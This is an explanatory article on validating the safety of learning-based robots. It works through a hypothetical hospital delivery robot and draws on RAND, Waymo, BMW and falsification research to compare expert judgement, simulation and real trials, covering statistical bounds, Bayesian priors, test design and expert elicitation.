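# Weighing expert judgement against simulated and real test data in the safety validation of learning-based robots

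## What experts can add to simulation and real trials

A learning-based robot perceives its surroundings or makes decisions using a model trained on data. Examples include automated cars and many drones, warehouse arms and delivery carts. Such a robot learns from examples how to tell a person from a laundry trolley, so an engineer who inspects the model finds numbers and no written rule to check. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance in a safety-critical system, and that evidence from the system in operation therefore matters more.

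The robot's surroundings add uncertainty too. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), lists the usual sources: imperfect models of the robot's motion, noisy sensors, loads whose weight distribution may be unknown, and nearby agents with their own plans. It also distinguishes three levels of safety requirement. A constraint may have to hold always, it may have to hold with at least a stated probability, or designers may only penalise violations to discourage them. The strictest level can rarely be guaranteed for a whole robot moving among people, because any guarantee depends on assumptions about the surroundings that may not hold.

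Safety validation means gathering and judging evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Its conclusion is usually a claim about the failure probability, which is the chance that the robot behaves unsafely on one demand, such as one crossing, one task or one mile. The claim only makes sense for stated operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, people and tasks for which the robot is meant to be safe.

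Evidence about that probability comes from real trials, simulation, and people who know the robot, its surroundings or its hazards. Real trials test the actual robot in the actual building, but they are slow and expensive, and nobody will deliberately put a frail patient in the robot's path. Simulation provides thousands of runs overnight without hurting anyone, but every run tests a model of the robot, the corridor and the people in it. Brunke and colleagues describe the transfer from simulation to real systems as a research area in itself. Experts can assess situations that nobody has yet tried or simulated, but they can also be wrong, sometimes even when they are very confident.

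In a hypothetical case, the maker of a hospital delivery robot claims that the robot makes unsafe contact in fewer than 1 in 1,000 corridor crossings. The robot has made 400 real crossings without contact and 20,000 simulated crossings with 10 contacts, a simulated rate of 1 in 2,000, or half the claimed limit. At first sight, these results seem to support the claim comfortably. The assessors can also consult five experts.

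### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the robot has the same failure probability $p$ on every crossing, and that the outcome of one crossing has no bearing on the next. The chance of one clean crossing is then $1-p$, and the chance of $n$ clean crossings in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A dangerous robot would seldom produce a long clean run. The usual convention is to look for the value of $p$ at which the observed run would have had only a 5% chance:

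$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This value is the 95% upper bound. When $n$ is large, it is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 400 clean crossings, the bound is about 7.5 in 1,000, more than seven times the rate in the maker's claim. Solving the formula for the number of clean crossings needed to support the claim gives $n = \ln(0.05)/\ln(1-0.001)$, or about 2,995. The robot has completed 13% of that number. A single contact would raise the requirement to roughly 4,740 crossings, and a second would raise it to about 6,300.

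The test can also exclude good robots. A robot with a true failure probability of 1 in 2,000, comfortably inside the claim, has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 crossings without contact. A hospital that required this would turn away such a robot nearly four times out of five.

The "95%" means that if the failure probability were above 7.5 in 1,000, the robot would complete 400 crossings without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 7.5 in 1,000, a claim that would require some view of the robot from before the trials. Zhao and colleagues point out that these two notions of confidence have radically different meanings, yet people make decisions based on either.

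### The road-mileage calculation

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

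Most of that burden comes from the rarity of deaths. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles, or two months with the same fleet. A validation team therefore needs far less test data if it measures a more frequent event, provided that event is relevant to the harm the team cares about.

The figure of 275 million miles is a lower limit, and nearly all its assumptions reduce the driving required. The calculation assumes that no one dies during the test, that the risk is the same on every mile, and that the human death rate is fixed and known exactly, although that rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. When Kalra and Paddock allowed for some deaths, they found that estimating a death rate equal to the human one to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement on human drivers requires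 more than 11 billion.

Ten years later, one fleet's mileage has reached the same order of magnitude as the smallest of these numbers. The robotaxi company Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), it adds about 50 million a quarter. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, gives a newer benchmark of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which would lower RAND's minimum to about 250 million miles.

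Even so, Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it says its mileage is too small for statistical significance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* noted that this was still the case after the June figures came out. At the national average rate, one would expect only about three deaths over 271 million miles, so few that chance can easily hide a real difference or create a false one. Waymo's comparison for injuries is much more reliable.

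Most of the miles also arrived too late to help decide whether the cars were safe to release, because they came from a service already carrying passengers. Scanlon and colleagues say that a first deployment has no driving history, so estimates of its safety rest on testing alone. Waymo calls its road record "retrospective validation" and judges readiness for release by a separate method. Outsiders often cannot calculate a crash rate. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, points out that US companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive.

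### When the trials stop being about the same robot

A constant failure probability is a more doubtful assumption for a learning-based robot than for most machines, because its makers retrain it. Zhao and colleagues accept the assumption for a finished version in unchanging conditions, but they note that thoroughly retraining a component, or moving the robot to another country, may change its failure probability. They also argue that the overall failure probability may stay roughly steady through small updates if a simple, unlearned safety mechanism, such as an emergency stop, catches most of the learned model's mistakes. That argument depends on the robot's design, so someone has to judge whether it holds.

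If the hospital robot's maker retrained its person detector after crossing 250, the assessors must decide whether to count all 400 clean crossings or only the 150 since the retraining. With 150, the upper bound is about 20 in 1,000. Waymo faces the same choice at a far larger scale and pools the miles from all its software versions, explaining that splitting them would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of a service, but it gives weaker support for a claim about the next version to be released.

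The places where a robot operates can also change. Scanlon and colleagues describe an automated fleet in San Francisco that was first tested in areas where human drivers had a lower crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, it drove more in denser districts, where the expected human crash rate was more than 30% above the county's. A good safety record in the early areas would have been weak evidence of safety in the later ones. The same problem would arise if a hospital robot were tested at night, when the corridors are empty, and then used during visiting hours.

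### What the simulated crossings would prove if the simulator were right

The 20,000 simulated crossings look like much stronger evidence than the real ones. The same reasoning extends to runs with failures by adding up the chances of seeing zero to ten contacts, and it gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.85 contacts per 1,000 crossings. If the simulated corridor were a faithful copy of the real one, this result would be enough to support the maker's claim.

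The 400 real crossings do little to show whether the simulator is faithful. If the true failure probability matched the simulated 0.5 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 400 crossings would be about 82%. If the true probability were ten times higher, at 5 in 1,000, the robot would be five times worse than the claim allows, but the chance of seeing no failures would still be about 13%.

Simulation can cover cases that would be too dangerous to test in real trials. Waymo reports a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the humans involved with its own driving system. The system avoided every simulated death when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of the collisions when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that would be hard for a company to get on the road. However, Waymo conducted the study itself, and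 the value of the results depends on how accurately the reconstruction captures what the other road users would have done.

### Four kinds of expert input

An assessor can ask an expert for at least four different kinds of judgement.

- Which hazards and factors matter. A ward nurse knows that patients walk with drip stands, that porters push beds round the blind corner at shift change, and that a confused patient may reach for the robot. If the simulator contains no drip stands, the 20,000 runs hold no evidence about them, and another 200,000 would hold none either.
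- Numerical probabilities. An expert might estimate how often someone steps out of a doorway within two metres of the robot, or might say, in an example that Zhao and colleagues use, "I am 80% confident" that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.
- Verdicts on recorded behaviour. Shown a recording of a crossing without contact, an expert can say whether the robot passed too close or braked too late. The trial log has only a zero for that crossing, so the verdict gets more out of a trial that the hospital has already paid for. Experts can equally look at the ten simulated contacts and say which of them would have hurt anybody.
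- Judgements of how relevant other evidence is. Do night crossings count towards daytime use? Do the crossings from before the retraining count at all? How closely do the simulated pedestrians behave like patients?

It helps to keep these requests separate, because they go wrong in different ways. If everybody forgets a hazard, nothing in the figures will reveal the omission. One can score a stated probability against what later happens, and check whether several judges agree about the same recording. An opinion about the simulator's relevance is harder to check, and doing so probably requires trials under matching conditions in simulation and reality. The right person to ask also depends on the request. The nurse is the obvious source on drip stands, and the engineer who trained the person detector is the obvious source on whether retraining has changed it, but each is a poor source on the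 other's subject.

Numerical probabilities and judgements of relevance affect the final estimate most directly. To see how, one needs a little Bayesian vocabulary.

### Prior, posterior and calibration

A prior is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of the failure probability seems before the test data are considered. The posterior is the prior updated with those data. The update shifts weight toward values that make the observed results more likely.

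In a simplified example, the hospital robot is either good, with a failure probability of 0.5 in 1,000, or bad, with a failure probability of 5 in 1,000. An assessor who thinks both equally likely starts with a prior of 50% on "good". A good robot would have an 82% chance of producing the clean run of 400, and a bad one would have a 13% chance. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance, then rescaling the results to add up to one, gives a posterior of about 86% on "good".

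After seeing the same 400 crossings, an assessor who began at 80% ends at 96%, while one who began at 20% ends at 60%. The gap would almost disappear after several thousand clean crossings, but people consult experts because nobody has that many.

More careful work finds an effect just as large. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) recalculated RAND's requirement of 275 million fatality-free miles for an assessor who already has some confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the least favourable posterior among all priors that fit the stated belief. With 90% prior confidence, the requirement fell to 69 million miles. With 10%, it rose to 476 million. They also considered an inspection vehicle on an offshore rig, a case on the scale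 of the hospital robot, with a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per mile. Given 90% prior confidence in a target ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles were enough, compared with 2,995 under the plain bound.

Expert judgement is attractive because a confident opinion can replace two thousand trials, but it is dangerous because it can do so even when the confidence is undeserved. Zhao and colleagues had in mind a belief with solid grounds, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means. However, an expert's general impression that the robot "seems very good" would go into the same formula and save just as many trials.

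This is why assessors care about calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. If an expert gives 80% to each of fifty statements and about forty prove correct, the expert is well calibrated at that level. If only twenty-five do, the expert's 80% should be read as about 50%, and the assessor in the example above who started at 80% on such advice should have started much lower. Nobody will learn the hospital robot's true failure probability any time soon, so assessors have to check an expert's calibration on other questions, whose answers they already have or will soon get.

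## Deciding which questions experts should answer

None of the assessors' five experts has the experience to say how likely the hospital robot is to hit somebody on a crossing. The robot has made only 400 crossings, and even a porter who had watched them all would have seen no contact. But the same porter has pushed beds along that corridor for years and knows roughly how often a patient with a drip stand comes the other way. So the assessors should first break the question into smaller ones, then find the best source for each.

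### Breaking up the failure probability

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for its first Level 3 driving system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. The paper is largely BMW's own account, and its authors warn that they made the examples, especially the numbers, less realistic to keep the method clear. It is therefore a good guide to the method but weak evidence of the car's safety.

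For a brief hazard, such as a car standing half in the lane, they write the injury rate as a product:

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_{\text{scenario}} \times p_{\text{behaviour}} \times p_{\text{collision}} \times p_{\text{injury}}$$

The terms are how often the situation arises per hour, the chance that the system then behaves wrongly, the chance that this causes a collision, and the chance that the collision injures somebody. BMW can take the first from its customers' cars, the third from simulation or simple physics, and the fourth from accident statistics, so testing only has to estimate the second.

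Some questions can be dropped at this stage because even the worst possible answer would leave the risk acceptable. In one example, a tree falls into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead. The analysts start from one such fall on a German motorway in ten years and cautiously assume one in five years, or about 6 dangerous falls per billion hours of driving. They also assume that the car never reacts, always crashes, and severely injures someone in one crash out of ten. This gives 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, which is 0.4% of the rate they assume for human drivers. Nobody therefore needs to find out how well the sensors detect falling trees.

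The half-blocked lane is much harder. It occurs about once every 50 hours, and in the example one crash in ten is fatal. To stay within a limit of one death per billion hours, the car may fail in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate that showing this by testing the whole car would take about 2 million trials without a failure. Experts have no experience of such rare events either. BMW's solution is to add redundant sensors, so that engineers can instead estimate several larger probabilities with tests of ordinary size.

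The hospital's assessors can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose the porter says that a drip stand is in the robot's path on 1 crossing in 20, and the maker claims fewer than 1 contact in 1,000 crossings. For that claim to hold, the robot must hit the drip stand in fewer than 1 meeting in 50, even if drip stands cause every contact. Supporting that limit with 95% confidence takes 149 staged meetings without contact, compared with 2,995 ordinary crossings for the whole claim. If drip stands are actually there on 1 crossing in 5, the limit becomes 1 meeting in 200, and the assessors need 598 meetings without contact. An error by the porter matters, but it is easy to catch, because the recordings of the 400 crossings should show about 20 drip stands if the porter is right.

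A first division of the work might look like this.

| Question about the hospital robot | First source | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What do people carry and push along this corridor? | Nurses and porters | They see it every day, and the simulator contains only what somebody put into it |
| How often is a drip stand in the robot's path? | Porters, then a count from the recordings | A rough guess is enough to plan the tests |
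| From how far away does the robot detect a drip stand? | Staged runs | A few dozen runs beat anybody's opinion |
| What could make two sensors miss the same person? | Engineers, then staged runs | Engineers can name causes, and tests can reproduce them |
| How often do two sensors miss the same person for a reason nobody has named? | None before release | It is too rare to test and outside anyone's experience |
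| How will patients behave once they are used to the robot? | None before release | It has not happened yet |

For the last two rows, the assessors can make a pessimistic assumption, change the robot, narrow its operating conditions, or monitor it for problems in service. BMW's framework includes all four options. In one example, the analysts calculate the maximum acceptable failure rate for automatic lane changes, judge that the planned sensors could not realistically meet it, and recommend dropping lane changes from the product. A hospital could similarly keep the robot out of the corridor during visiting hours.

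### Testing what the experts suspect

Once the analysts know which hazards matter, they need to know what makes the sensors perform worse. BMW starts with a list from its specialists. For the half-blocked lane, they suspect that four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects the other car: how far to the side that car stands, its angle, the speed of the car carrying the sensor, and rain. They set a low and a high value for each factor, such as 8 and 17 metres per second for speed, and then test the factors on a track.

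The obvious plan is to change one factor at a time. The team measures the detection distance with all four factors low, then raises each factor in turn while keeping the others low. The team runs each of these five settings 20 times, for a total of 100 runs. In the paper's example, these runs show that sideways position and speed affect the detection distance, but they show no effect of angle or rain.

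A factorial design instead tests every combination of low and high. Four factors give 16 combinations, and repeating each six times takes 96 runs. These runs show the same two effects, plus an effect of angle and an interaction between angle and speed, meaning the effect of each depends on the level of the other. The confidence intervals are also about a third narrower, despite the four fewer runs.

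Werling and colleagues generated these data from a formula of their own, which makes it possible to see exactly what went wrong. With each factor coded as −1 for low and +1 for high, the sensor's response is

$$y = 3 + x_1 - 2x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_2x_3 + \text{noise},$$

where $x_1$ is sideways position, $x_2$ angle and $x_3$ speed. At low speed, $x_3 = -1$, so the two terms containing the angle become $-2x_2 + 2x_2$ and cancel. The one-at-a-time plan changes the angle only at low speed, where the angle has no effect whatever. A million repetitions would not have found it. At high speed the same two terms add up to $-4x_2$, the largest effect of angle anywhere in the example.

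Real influences will seldom cancel this neatly, so the example probably exaggerates how often the simple plan misses something completely. The factorial design would give narrower intervals even without the cancellation, because all 96 runs contribute to every estimate, with 48 at the high level of a factor and 48 at the low. The simple plan compares 20 runs with 20.

The same mistake could happen in the hospital. A nurse suspects that drip stands cause the robot to fail, and an engineer suspects dim light. The team tests a drip stand in good light and an ordinary pedestrian in dim light, and finds no problem in either test. But the robot may miss a drip stand's thin metal pole only when the light is dim.

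Each new factor doubles the number of combinations in a factorial design, so ten factors need 1,024. BMW's specialists can shrink the design by identifying implausible interactions, which Werling and colleagues say drastically reduces testing. But the remaining runs may be unable to check these judgements. If the specialists wrongly rule out an interaction, the tests could miss it, just as a one-at-a-time plan would. As a precaution, BMW's team sensibly keeps any factor that remains in doubt and any weak factor that affects several sensors at once.

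The team also records the raw sensor data from every run, to test each new version of the software on it without going back to the track. Doing the same would help with the hospital robot, whose maker retrained the person detector after crossing 250. The assessors could run the new detector on the recordings of the first 250 crossings and see what it misses. The replay would test only the robot's perception, because if the robot had seen something different, it and the people around it might have moved differently.

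An experiment can show that a factor on the experts' list has little effect, but it rarely reveals one that nobody thought of, because the effect of an omitted factor becomes part of the noise. In another of the paper's invented examples, the listed factors account for about 48% of the variation in a sensor's detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the analysts carry the rest forward as random error. With a real sensor, a remainder that large would be a good reason to go back to the experts and ask what else differed between the runs.

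### The diagram that experts draw

The analysts next have to combine the pieces. They cannot collect enough data on every combination of speed, angle, vehicle type, sensor error and injury, so they ask experts which of these directly affect which others. The experts draw the answer as a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The probability of a complete situation is then a product with one term per node:

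$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_i \mid \text{direct causes of } x_i\big)$$

Each term can then come from a different dataset. BMW's customer cars, for example, record whether a blocking vehicle is a car or a truck but not its mass, which affects how badly a crash injures people. The analysts take the vehicle type from the fleet data, in which 72% of blocking vehicles are cars and 28% are trucks, and the mass for each type from accident research. This works if mass is unrelated to the other factors once the type is known. That assumption comes from the experts rather than from either dataset.

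Omitting an arrow from the model is as strong a claim as drawing one. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the car detects obstacles late when it also needs longer to stop. If the experts leave rain out as a common cause, the model will combine late detection with a dry road far too often and underestimate the risk, even though none of the probabilities it multiplies would look wrong on its own.

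Once the network is complete, a computer samples many random situations from it and counts the injuries. For the half-blocked lane, 100,000 samples give 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters, with a 95% interval of about ±1.1. The interval covers only the randomness of the sampling, so it would be just as narrow if the experts had put the wrong arrows in the network.

At one encounter every 50 hours, the result is more than seven times the example's human benchmark. The analysts then check which inputs affect it most. They find that speed has by far the largest effect and that better control of the car's braking would hardly help, so they limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. A sensitivity analysis like this is also a good way to decide what to ask experts, because it identifies questions whose answers would hardly change the result, such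 as those about braking for this hazard.

### How much an assumption of independence can carry

The redundant sensors from BMW's design show how much can rest on a single judgement. A camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. To avoid reading zero misses as a zero probability, Werling and colleagues add one to the failures and two to the trials, and obtain

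$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1002}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{2}{1002}, \qquad p_3 = \frac{3}{1002}.$$

The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of that is

$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011,$$

or 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 clean encounters. The assumption of independence has therefore done the work of some 99,000 trials.

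Now suppose that once in 10,000 encounters something hides the pedestrian from two sensors together. This figure is hypothetical, but the mechanism is not far-fetched. Werling and colleagues themselves note that radar and lidar can both confuse a stationary object with the background. The failure probability becomes roughly

$$0.0001 + 0.000011 = 0.000111,$$

ten times higher than before. The test would probably have given no warning, because 1,000 encounters have only about a 10% chance of including even one such event. Showing with 95% confidence that joint failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without one. Showing that they are rarer than 1.1 in 100,000 would take over 270,000.

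BMW justifies its assumption by noting that the sensors work on different physical principles and that the team trains each sensor's software on separate data. Although these are good reasons, they are based on the system's design, and the paper concedes that designers can reduce common influences on performance but not eliminate them.

Asking an engineer what could blind two sensors at once is more useful than asking whether the sensors are independent. The engineer can respond with a list of conditions, such as low sun, a wet floor or a motionless person, all of which the team can stage. Asking about independence gets only a yes or a no, and a confident yes would let the maker skip 99,000 trials.

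Ordinary errors also offer a partial check. Complete misses are rare, but every run gives a detection distance for each sensor. If two sensors both detect people later than expected on the same runs, even after allowing for every listed factor, they probably share an unlisted cause. Werling and colleagues report such leftover correlation between the position and speed errors of one camera system. Finding no correlation would be less reassuring about rare complete misses than about everyday errors.

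### Hints for a search and numbers for an estimate

So far the experts' judgements have helped estimate risk. They can also help search for failures. In this search, known as falsification, a program tries to find simulated conditions that make the robot break a safety rule, and an expert can suggest where to look. If the expert is wrong, the simulator runs the suggested case, the robot breaks no rule, and the search continues.

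*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) includes a search method that uses expert hints in this way. The program scores every possible test by how promising it is, then multiplies the score by $\pi^{\beta/n}$, where $\pi$ is the probability the expert assigns to the test's conditions, $\beta$ is a measure of confidence in the expert, and $n$ is the current step number. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.7, conditions that the expert considers 100 times more promising than others get a 25-fold advantage at the first step. The advantage shrinks to 1.4-fold by the tenth step and to less than 1.02-fold by the two-hundredth.

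The hint in their experiments was that failures lie at the extremes of the range of conditions. Across five simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway while other cars merge from a slip road, the hinted search found more failures than the other searches only in the landing task. Because the hint was generic, these results provide little evidence of what a specialist who knew the particular robot could contribute.

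Their own method combines crude simulators that need little computation with a detailed one. At each step, the program chooses which conditions to test and which simulator to use, based on the expected information gain per unit of computation. Compared with using only the detailed simulator, this reduced the computation needed to find one confirmed failure by between 3% and 70%, depending on the task and on whether the program had two or three simulators. It also needed less computation per confirmed failure than the expert hint did in all five tasks. In four of the tasks, however, the detailed simulator alone found more failures in the same number of steps. A failure counted as confirmed if the detailed simulator reproduced it, so none of these results involves a physical robot.

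Experts also decided what to leave out of the crude simulators and, in the group's first paper, how many resources each simulator used. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, assumed that a detailed run used five times the resources of a crude one. The later paper criticises this because the assumed ratio steers the whole search, and instead calculates the ratio from measured running times and the similarity of the simulators' outputs. For its new simulators, the ratios ranged from 2.6 to 27.2. Running times are easy to measure, so there was little reason to rely on judgement. *Safety Validation of Learning-Based Autonomous Systems* (Baheri, 2024) describes the research programme's wider aim as safety validation that draws on several sources of information.

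### When "no failures found" means little

A wrong hint in a search does less damage than a wrong number in an estimate, but only if the search can recover from the hint and continues long enough to do so. If an expert declares some conditions impossible and gives them a probability of zero, the search can't recover them, because zero raised to any positive exponent is still zero.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, show how many test cases expert rules can exclude. They simulated a worker sharing a workspace with a robot arm and a mobile robot. The worker performs six actions in a row, each of which can be walking, waiting, picking up a part or putting it down, so there are 4,096 possible sequences. Rules about the work, such as that nobody can put down a part before picking it up, reduced these to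 266. That rule is safe to use because breaking it is physically impossible, but it would be unsafe to assume that no one walks behind the mobile robot while it reverses, since a worker could do so.

The researchers had deliberately built safety flaws into the workspace so that they could compare searches by the number of hazardous behaviours each one found. Their best guided search began with the sequences closest to the normal routine, then concentrated on those that had looked riskiest. With 500 simulation runs, it found 34 hazardous behaviours on average, against 26.7 for a random search. With 300 runs, it found 16.9, no better than the random search's 17.2, because it could try only 180 of the 266 sequences in its first pass and never reached the 86 furthest from the routine. All the searches used the same rules, so the comparison does not measure how much the rules helped.

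Suppose the hospital's experts are sure that the blind corner is the dangerous place, so the assessors run 190 of 200 simulated crossings there and 10 in the lift lobby. If the robot actually fails in the lobby 1 time in 20, there is a 60% chance that those 10 crossings will show no failures. With 40 crossings in the lobby, the chance would be 13%. If they saw no failures, the assessors would report "200 crossings in the most hazardous conditions, no failures found", which would sound impressive even though the experts' hint had led them to test the lobby too little.

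The assessors also cannot put those 200 runs into the previous section's formula for a clean record, because it applies to crossings that represent normal use, and these do not. They should therefore keep some of the budget for conditions drawn at random from normal use, and report how they allocated all the runs. They could also copy Huck and colleagues and plant a few flaws without telling whoever runs the search. If the search misses most of the planted flaws, its failure to find others is very weak evidence that there are none.

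Unlike a hint about what to test, a number used in an estimate is not automatically checked. If the porter says that drip stands appear on 1 crossing in 20 and nobody looks at the recordings, that figure influences the assessment as much at the end as at the start. Simulating a million crossings at that rate makes the result look more precise but doesn't show whether the rate is right. When an expert's judgement could be used either way, it is generally better to use it first as a hint. If it has to be a number, someone should write down which observation would show it to be wrong.

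### Setting the methods against one another

Comparing methods can expose mistakes that experts make when they build the models. *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2019) compares three methods of checking the same safety requirements for a robot that hands objects to a person. The first is model checking, in which a program works through every possible course of events in a simplified model. The second is a more realistic simulation, which could cover only a sample of the possibilities. The third is a still smaller number of experiments with the real robot.

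People write the models and translate the requirements by hand, so they sometimes make mistakes. If a requirement holds in the simplified model but fails in the simulation, at least one of them is wrong. Webster and colleagues traced such discrepancies to their causes, corrected the models or the requirements, and repeated this until the methods agreed.

Reviewers should treat agreement reached in this way with some caution, because a team that keeps adjusting its models until they match will usually succeed. The models will also agree from the start if an expert gave both the same mistaken assumption. Data from real experiments are the best protection against both problems, but they are also the scarcest. An outside reviewer should ask to see the discrepancies as well as the final agreement, and should be more suspicious if there were none.

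### When analysts rate the same hazard differently

In the car industry, analysts commonly rate a hazard by how often the situation arises, how easily people can avoid harm, and how severe the injury would be. They then use a table to convert these ratings into a required level of care. Werling and colleagues say that even approximate calculations often lead to more consistent decisions than purely verbal ratings, but they offer no measurements to support this.

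Huck and colleagues avoid human ratings because a computer cannot easily reproduce them. Their formula gives zero risk when the robot moves slowly, a rising value as a faster robot gets closer to the worker, and a value above one, depending on the force, when the robot makes contact. Two analysts with the same simulation will always get the same score, but the formula could still be wrong for a hospital, where a push that a porter would barely notice might break a frail patient's hip.

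Disagreement is most useful when the analysts estimate each part of a hazard separately and write down their numbers before they hear anyone else's. Suppose one analyst thinks that a drip stand is in the way on 1 crossing in 20, that the robot then fails to stop 1 time in 100, and that 1 contact in 10 causes an injury. Multiplying these gives 1 injury in 20,000 crossings. A colleague whose numbers are three times higher at every step gets about 1 in 740, which is 27 times higher.

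Because the analysts gave a separate number for each step, the assessors can check the first two steps against data. They can count drip stands in the recordings and stage some encounters to see how often the robot stops. Overall ratings alone would have left them with one "low" and one "high". If the results settle the first two steps, the analysts will differ by a factor of three instead of 27. The remaining disagreement is about how easily a contact injures a patient, and the assessors need a doctor to answer that more than they need either analyst.

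## Obtaining probabilities from experts

Simply asking the five hospital experts how likely the robot is to hit somebody would produce nearly useless numbers. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, cite psychological research showing that people do not give accurate probabilities when asked this way. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting more accurate ones. The assessors choose people with different kinds of knowledge, define the quantity to be estimated, brief everyone on the same evidence and collect private estimates. The experts then discuss their reasons, and each gives a final estimate.

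British government guidance, quoted in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025), calls formal elicitation "costly in time and resource". It is therefore best kept for quantities that matter to the decision and that no reasonable test can supply. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), written for the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, likewise does not accept elicitation as a substitute for data that an applicant could reasonably obtain.

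### Whom to ask

Walls, Quigley and Balderstone, in *Elicitation of Structured Engineering Judgement to Inform a Focussed FMEA*, treat the choice of experts as a sampling problem. They list the areas of knowledge a design involves, such as its parts, manufacture, use and maintenance, and pick at least one engineer for each. They also favour some overlap between the engineers' expertise, to cover the areas where specialisms meet.

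For the hospital robot, suppose the assessors choose a ward nurse, a porter, the engineer who trained the person detector, an independent safety engineer, and a researcher who studies how people walk around robots. Several of them have something to gain or lose, such as the detector engineer, who works for the maker, and the porter, who may fear for his job. Such interests can distort their answers, which Bedford and colleagues call motivational bias. Excluding everybody with an interest would exclude most of the people who know the robot, so the assessors should record each expert's interests beside the answer and ensure that no single party supplies the whole panel. Kotra and colleagues note that critics faulted the US Department of Energy for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors, and the same criticism would apply to a panel of five engineers from the robot's maker.

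A facilitator who gives no estimates should run the sessions. The facilitator needs to understand probability and know enough about the robot to follow an argument. Walls and colleagues suggest using two people if nobody has both skills.

### Making the question answerable

When asked "Is the robot safe at junctions?", a nurse might think of a broken hip, an engineer of a missed detection, and a porter of a bed stuck behind a stationary robot. They could then give different answers even if they had the same beliefs about the robot.

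Bedford and colleagues report a strong argument for asking experts only about things that somebody could observe. This means asking for a number of contacts rather than a failure probability, which nobody can observe. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, add that questions about observable values suit experts who find a model's parameters hard to think about. The analyst then has the extra work of inferring the parameters from the answers.

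So the assessors replace "safe" with an event that someone watching a recording could tick off. They say where a crossing begins and ends, and specify the software version. They also have to deal with what happens after the first accident, when the hospital would probably stop the robot and the maker would try to fix it. Walls and colleagues ask engineers for the chance that a problem causes a fault if nobody corrects it, which keeps guesses about future repairs out of the answer. The question becomes:

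> Assume that robots running the current software make 100,000 crossings in this hospital during ordinary deliveries, and that nobody changes or withdraws them, whatever happens. A crossing starts three metres before a junction of two corridors and ends three metres past it. On how many of these crossings will a moving robot, or its load, touch a person or anything the person is holding, pushing or attached to?

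The maker has to accept this as the meaning of "unsafe contact", or the answers and the claim will be about different events. The claim then means fewer than 100 contacts in 100,000 crossings. Asking about this many crossings reduces the effect of chance on the answers. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the count over 100,000 crossings would fall between about 84 and 116 nine times out of ten. Over 1,000 crossings it would usually be zero, one or two, and an expert's wide range might reflect only chance variation in the count.

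Each expert gives three values. The true count should have a 5% chance of being below the first, an even chance of being above or below the second, and a 5% chance of being above the third. The facilitator asks for the lowest and highest values first, because people who start from the middle one tend not to move far enough from it.

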